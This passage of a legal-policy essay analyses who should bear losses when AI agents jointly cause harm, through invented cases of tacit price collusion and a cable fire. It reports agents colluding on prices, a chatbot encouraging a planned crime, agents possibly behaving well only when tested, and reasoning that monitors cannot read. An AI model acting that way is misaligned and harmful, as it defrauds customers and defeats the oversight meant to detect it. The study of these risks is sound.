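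A court would also have to decide whether the overcharge is indivisible. The shops could argue that it is easy to divide because each customer has a receipt from one shop, just as the dead trees and grass in *Landers* had been in the path of one leak. But each shop could keep its price high only because the other did. If the shops are the same size, either owner could have removed about 26,200 of the 34,000 by capping the price at 1.47. Those amounts add up to 52,400, more than the whole overcharge, so a court could not divide the loss according to how much each shop could have prevented.

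But in variants (a) and (b), a court would probably never reach these questions, because none of the four rules turns lawful conduct into a wrong. The pipeline companies had allegedly let their pipes leak through carelessness, the hunters had fired towards a man they could see, and the drug makers had allegedly sold a dangerous drug without testing it properly. By contrast, a shop that arrives at a high price without an agreement generally breaches no duty to its customers. Its software isn't defective in the ordinary sense either, because it found a profitable price, which is what the shop bought it to do.

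Even if the owners were careless not to test their systems, they would be liable for that carelessness only if they had a duty to protect customers from this kind of loss, and shops have no general duty to charge a competitive price. So the shops would owe nothing in tort under either column of the table. Variant (c) could be different if competition law treated the agents' price floor as the owners' own agreement, because that agreement would be a wrong on which customers could base a claim.

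### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will give injured people a stronger claim against developers. It covers products that come onto the market or into use after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

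The directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after release, and how other products that people can be expected to use with it may foreseeably affect it.

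The tenant could therefore argue that a freezer agent which learns to overload a shared cable is defective, even if it was harmless on the day of sale. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if the cause is software still under their control. A developer that sends updates to the agent could not escape liability just by showing that the agent learned the behaviour in the shop. It would escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge had not been advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defence depends on what experts could have discovered rather than what this developer knew, so each published experiment on agents that learn to coordinate makes it harder to use.

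Several businesses can be liable for one defect, including the manufacturer, the maker of a faulty component and, for products from outside the EU, the importer. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. A shop that only uses an agent it bought does not, but a shop may count as the manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use or substantially modified it before putting it into service. If the shops' agents came from two developers and both were defective, the tenant could claim the whole loss from either developer. If only one agent was defective, the neighbouring owner's carelessness would not reduce the amount its developer had to pay.

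The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the tenant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can require the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the agent was defective if the developer does not. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the tenant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or link unless the developer proves otherwise.

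None of this helps the customers who paid 1.81, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for business. It also covers financial losses that follow from such damage, such as the tenant's hotel bill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and contrasts the directive with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who themselves bear the losses from the bank's AI agent.

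A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed and let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, in some circumstances, presume that a fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file records that Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of that year, had been interested in continuing the work.

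Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was enough. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies involved in building and using one AI system. The withdrawn directive could have helped the tenant sue the two shop owners, whom the product rules mostly do not cover. It would have helped the shops' customers much less, because making fault easier to prove does not make a lawful price unlawful.

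### When agents leave no record

A claimant needs evidence even when the law is on their side. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan discusses systems in which one agent splits up a task and passes the parts to agents from other companies. Nobody chose that particular combination of agents, and often nobody recorded the messages between them.

Suppose the first shop's freezer agent asks a second company's agent how much power the cable can carry, and the second agent gets the figure from a third. The third might have looked up the wrong building, the second might have misread the answer, or the first might have asked the wrong question. If the agents kept no record of these exchanges, the tenant knows that the cable burned but not which agent made the mistake.

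Srinivasan thinks existing legal doctrines fit such a chain badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here an agent chose them while it was working. An employer's liability for its employees depends on someone having authorised the work, and the shop owner may not know the third agent exists. Joint liability could in theory cover all three companies, but without records the claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and the court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

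The last point overstates the problem of dividing the fault. In *Landers*, *Summers* and *Michie*, the courts relieved claimants of dividing it because they could not do so. But those claimants knew whom to sue and what each defendant had done wrong. The tenant may not know that a third company was involved, and has no way to show that the company's agent made a mistake. Missing records therefore harm the tenant's claim mainly before apportionment, when the tenant must identify the defendants and prove fault, and no rule about sharing the loss can make up for that.

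California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan adds that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not make clear which company is barred from this defense.

In variant (a) of the pricing case, the systems send no messages, so an investigator would need each system's record of the prices it saw and the prices it chose. Variant (c) is easier to investigate, provided somebody kept the messages.

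### Conspiracy and complicity in criminal law

Criminal law requires a shared plan more often than tort law does. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, so the owners in variants (a) and (b) are not guilty of it. The agents in variant (c) exchanged something like promises, but the law does not treat software as a person who can conspire.

Complicity, which means helping or encouraging somebody else's crime, does not require an agreement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under UK law an accomplice must intentionally help or encourage the crime, knowing the facts that make it criminal. Slight help or encouragement can be enough. In one judge's example, a man encourages a killing by answering "oh goody" when he hears that somebody plans to kill his wife.

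An AI system can easily produce words that encourage a crime, but it lacks the intention the law requires of an accomplice. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into royal grounds in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. When he told a chatbot about his plan, it called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. A human friend who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accomplice, but the law regards a chatbot as software with no mind, and therefore no guilty mind.

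That leaves the people around the system, and a prosecutor must consider each of them separately. The law treats an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief, and someone who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime is in much the same position. The same principle can protect people an agent deceives. Krook imagines agents that hire people online for small jobs that together make up a crime, and expects each worker's guilt to depend on what that worker knew.

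Some crimes require only recklessness, which usually means knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. If one shop owner had received several warnings that the cable was overheating and left the freezer agent running, a prosecutor might charge that owner with recklessly damaging the flat. The charge would not depend on what the other owner knew or did. Strict-liability offences require no guilty mind for at least part of the offence. Krook would like more of them to apply to AI, but legislatures would have to create those offences before an owner could be guilty of one.

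In variant (c), an owner might read the messages in July and tell the agent to keep to the price floor. From then on the owner has their own intention, and a prosecutor could argue that the agent is merely the owner's tool. But if the rival owner still doesn't know about the floor, it is hard to say whom the first owner has agreed with.

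## How the burden could be divided

Under current law, customers in variants (a) and (b) would probably recover nothing. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British expert group, thinks English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without special rules. But English private law mostly requires a wrong or a defect, and the overcharge may involve neither. If a legislature decides that customers should get the 34,000 back whenever learning systems hold prices up, it still has to decide who pays.

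### Strict liability for the deployer

The simplest rule makes each shop repay its own customers, whether or not it did anything wrong. If the shops are the same size, each repays 17,000 a month. List suggests strict liability of this kind, which already exists in the food industry, for systems that are not fit for blame but society still wants to use. The rule assumes that deployers have enough control to prevent the harm, and it applies regardless of what they knew. This is attractive because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains, if liability depended on culpability, the people who design and operate an agent could all use its autonomy as an excuse.

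Each shop earns about 13,000 a month more at 1.81 than at 1.47. That is less than the 17,000 it would repay, because it also loses some sales at the higher price. A shop that expected to repay every time would therefore prefer 1.47, but one that expected to repay less than about three-quarters of the time would still gain by charging 1.81.

The rule is hard on an owner who bought a well-tested system and watched it closely. David Vladeck, who wants strict liability for self-driving cars regardless of fault, treats it as a kind of court-run insurance that spreads costs and protects blameless victims. A more direct reply in the pricing case is that the owner is mostly returning money it would not have earned under competition. However, after repaying 17,000, the shop has almost 4,000 a month less than it would have earned at 1.47.

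Taking away only the shops' gains would avoid that, though customers would then recover about 26,000 of the 34,000 they lost. *Agents of Chaos* mentions a legal basis for such a rule, unjust enrichment, which lets courts take profits that someone made unjustly at other people's expense. Scholars have proposed using it against AI developers, but here the shops have most of the money.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, object that strict liability for all AI would hold back useful inventions. They would keep fault as the test where harm is foreseeable, but change the Hand formula, a standard way of judging fault. Under that formula, a party is careless if *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *B* the cost of preventing it. They would replace *B* with *B* + *U*, where *U* is the benefit to society from AI.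 If a quarter of all pairs of shops end up overcharging by 34,000 a month, *P* × *L* is 8,500 a month. A developer that skipped an effective test costing 5,000 would be careless under the usual formula, but not if *U* exceeded 3,500. That seems too lenient, since running the test would not have deprived society of the software's benefits.

### Liability for whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

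Economists who study accident law often recommend putting liability on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents. The provider would be responsible for unsafe automation under its control, and the account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning.

This assumes that a court can find out what each party could have done and at what cost. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) offers some help. It models a contest in which designers choose the settings of their pricing algorithms, and finds that prices end up close to competitive when each designer's settings are the best reply to the others'. High prices would then be traceable to the designers' choices. But a shop that sets how much weight its system gives future profits is also partly a designer.

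Suppose a local market study that would tell an owner where to cap the price costs 5,000. In variant (b), suppose the developer could test two copies together and retrain them for 60,000. If it supplies twenty pairs of shops, prevention costs it 3,000 a pair. These figures are invented. The table compares the two rules for a pair of shops that reaches 1.81.

| Variant | Strict liability for deployers | Liability for the cheapest preventer | Reason for the cheapest-preventer result |
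|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Separate systems | Each shop repays 17,000 | Each shop repays 17,000 | Neither developer can test the pair, but each owner can cap a price |
| (b) One developer's system | Each shop repays 17,000 | The developer repays 34,000 | One round of retraining protects customers in every town |
| (c) Messages and a price floor | Each shop repays 17,000 | Each shop repays 17,000 | An owner can stop an agent from writing to rivals at almost no cost |

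Strict liability produces the same result each time because it depends only on who used the system. The cheapest-preventer rule depends on who has access to what, so the burden moves to the developer once the developer has both systems. The burden might also move to the developer in variant (c) if the developer could block such messages for all its customers by changing one default setting.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that a model provider can raise its fees to pass its liability on to the firms that use its model. If five of the twenty pairs in variant (b) overcharge, the developer owes 170,000 a month, or 4,250 for each of its forty shops. A shop charging 1.81 would happily pay that to keep a gain of 13,000, while a shop in a competitive town would be paying for overcharges elsewhere. The developer still has a strong reason to spend 60,000 on retraining, but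 the shops have hardly any reason to check their prices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally that where several parties could each reduce a harm, any party the rule leaves out will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

### Joint liability along the chain

Making both the developer and the deployer liable deals with that problem. It also suits the way knowledge is divided, since users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues for joint liability where a system keeps changing in use, partly because it would encourage developers and deployers to fix problems together. Under joint liability, developers could not use contracts to shift the duty to correct unlawful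 outcomes to their customers.

In variant (b), a buyer could then claim from the developer or from either shop, and whoever paid could recover from the others. This is unfair to a party that still has money when the rest are bankrupt, because it has to cover their shares. Defenders can reply that somebody must bear the missing shares, and that the customers did least to cause the loss. This reply is weaker in variant (a), which has two separate chains. Making one shop's developer repay customers of the other shop, whose system it has never seen, would be harsh, so each chain should probably answer only for its own shop's 17,000.

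According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's 2026 law divides liability for discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, and adds no new joint and several liability. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend. The law also voids contract terms that would shield a party from liability for its own violations.

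Dividing the burden by fault requires somebody to judge each party's share, and people can shift a machine's share onto the victim or the user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault. They then had to divide the fault again without the system, because the law does not treat it as a person. In 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant answers, depending on the measure, some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user.

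Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. That would help a victim if fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not if it shifts to the victim, since courts generally subtract the victim's own share of fault from the damages.

### Someone who accepts liability in advance

List would assign responsibility before the system starts work. If an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting is not fit to be blamed, its legal representatives would have to take full responsibility for what it does, and might need assets or insurance to meet that responsibility. List also supports equipping systems with something like a flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct the systems' decisions.

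Under this rule, the person who signs must judge the risk well enough to accept or insure it, even if they cannot predict what the system will do. An insurer might demand tests before offering a policy. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their clients sometimes rely on lawyers instead of safety engineers to limit their liability, and hide findings that could prevent the next accident.

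List quotes Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, which is that an officer may have to answer for actions they had no control over. An owner in variant (a) would likewise accept responsibility for a price that partly depends on a rival's software. List's concern is that people could otherwise escape liability by handing risky decisions to a machine, and an owner who dislikes the terms can set prices by hand. This is a fair answer to the objection for a supermarket chain, but a small shop might sign whatever terms its supplier offers. That is a reason to accept the principle in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that recording a business as a system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

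Regulators would also have to decide whether selling phone cases is a high-stakes setting, and it probably isn't.

### Treating the agents as one company

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, look to company law to handle harm that many agents cause together. A company is liable as a single entity, so a victim does not have to work out which employee did what. They think lawmakers and engineers could build similar structures for groups of agents. Each agent would carry an identity tied to its verified legal owner. An agent could also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks. If it behaved maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

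This approach requires less knowledge about individual agents than any rule based on fault, but someone must be able to say which agents belong to the group. That is possible in a marketplace that agents must register to enter. The systems in variants (a) and (b) have not joined anything, and experiments on similar pairs suggest that they do not behave like one agent. If the law treated them as one, and the new entity held only 10,000 in bonds, customers would lose the other 24,000 unless they could also claim from the owners.

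A careful owner could lose a bond because of what another member's agent did. That risk would give members a reason to watch one another, which is useful for freezers on a shared cable but awkward for competitors, who would be supervising each other's prices. Tomašev and colleagues cite company law as evidence that the problem can be solved, but do not claim to have the new structures ready. Their requirement that every agent have an identifiable owner seems more useful for rival shops than the single entity.

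### Certification before agents set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that, before firms let their agents make market decisions, they show through behavioural tests that the agents do not undermine competition. In the paper's experiments, two copies of a small DeepSeek model played the same pricing game as the two shops. When told to maximise profit, they charged 1.67 on average. When also told to avoid collusion, they raised the price to 1.90 and earned less. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

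The researchers then adjusted the small model's internal activity while it reasoned. One adjustment lowered the price to 1.49, and the opposite one raised profits 78 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Other language models could not tell the two adjustments apart by reading the reasoning. An owner's instructions and an agent's written reasoning may therefore both be poor evidence of how the agent will set prices.

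A certificate would depend on the prices and profits observed in tests against several kinds of rival. The tests would be secret and would change regularly. The certificate would lapse if the firm altered the prompt or retrained the model. An agent might still recognise a test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, so the paper suggests looking for signs of this inside the model.

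Critics can object that machines would face a stricter standard than people, as Ohlhausen's comparison with Bob suggests. Part of the paper's reply is that people find tacit collusion hard to sustain, though some petrol retailers have managed it without talking. Its stronger point is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because courts cannot verify it, and software, as Sethi argues, is easier to examine than a manager. The proposal is harder to defend where it would treat using these agents as implying an intention to collude. An owner who had forbidden collusion would start under suspicion, and a small shop would be less able to afford to clear itself.

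Certificates are also less reliable when a seller faces rivals that nobody included in the test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes an audit of each seller's own data that the seller can pass whatever its competitors do. The audit measures calibrated regret, which *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops further. This is roughly the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing the prices it charged with different ones, taking its rivals' prices as given. A shop that charged 1.81 but would have earned 12 per cent more at 1.63 has high regret and would probably fail the audit, even if actually cutting its price would have started a price war.

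*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests legal safe harbours for algorithms that pass statistical tests, which would give firms a good reason to take the tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification. A reasonable compromise would protect a certified firm from fines but still make it repay any overcharge, because it has its customers' money whether or not it is certified.

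### When every system passed its test

Suppose three shops use the shared power cable, which can carry one shop's freezers but not two, and their agents come from three different developers. Each agent passed its own test and never exceeds its shop's limit. All three learn to run the freezers in the hour when electricity is cheapest, and the overloaded cable starts a fire that does 100,000 of damage to the flat upstairs. Any two shops would still have overloaded the cable, so no owner could have prevented the fire by switching off one agent.

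*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that product claims fit such cases badly, because every component may be working as specified. More testing would help only up to a point, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. With ten kinds of freezer agent on the market, there are already 220 possible groups of three, including groups with more than one agent of the same kind.

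Under strict liability, the tenant can still claim from the three deployers without showing that any of them made the difference. If they share equally, each pays about 33,300. But the deployers saved only a little electricity, so these payments can't be justified as merely returning a gain. Another rule would assign liability to whoever could have prevented the fire most cheaply. That may be the landlord, who could have fitted a better circuit breaker. If nobody could have prevented the fire cheaply, it is unclear who would be liable under this rule.

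The overcharge is easier to deal with than the fire in this respect. Even if three pricing systems reach 1.81 only because of the mix, each receipt shows which shop has the customer's money. Strict liability for deployers therefore seems the best basic rule for pricing, with deployers entitled to recover from the developer in variant (b).

Dividing the burden among deployers fails when nobody can list them. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where an agent may pick up strategies from thousands of other agents, so the harm it does cannot be traced to any one person's choices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, similarly find failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

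### Paying victims from a common fund

For harms like these, Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect bank deposits. Each sector of the AI industry would pay in ahead of time, and membership would probably be compulsory, because otherwise the riskiest firms would be the keenest to join. A victim could claim when the failure was unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too complex or costly. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

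With a fund, the tenant would not need to prove fault or identify the agents' owners, and could be paid much sooner than by waiting for a judgment. A fund is probably the best answer for a serious loss that no liability rule can assign fairly.

A guarantee scheme is a poor substitute for repaying the shops' customers. Many experts think such schemes should cover only substantial losses, and an extra 0.34 on a phone case is not substantial. A flat levy would also let a shop charging 1.81 keep most of its gain at the expense of more competitive shops. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer contributions that rise with risk, but setting them requires much the same testing as certification.

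No-fault accident schemes can encourage carelessness and often pay only part of the loss. Letting the compensation fund recover money from careless firms would reduce both problems, but someone would then have to investigate the cause, which would make the scheme slower and more like a lawsuit.

Compensation funds also tend to be less public than courts. The tenant might receive the full 100,000 without any owner having to explain what their agent did, although Kiener would say that the owners owe an explanation even if they were not at fault. Once the cable is replaced, the three agents will go back to cooling in the cheapest hour unless someone has the authority to stop them.
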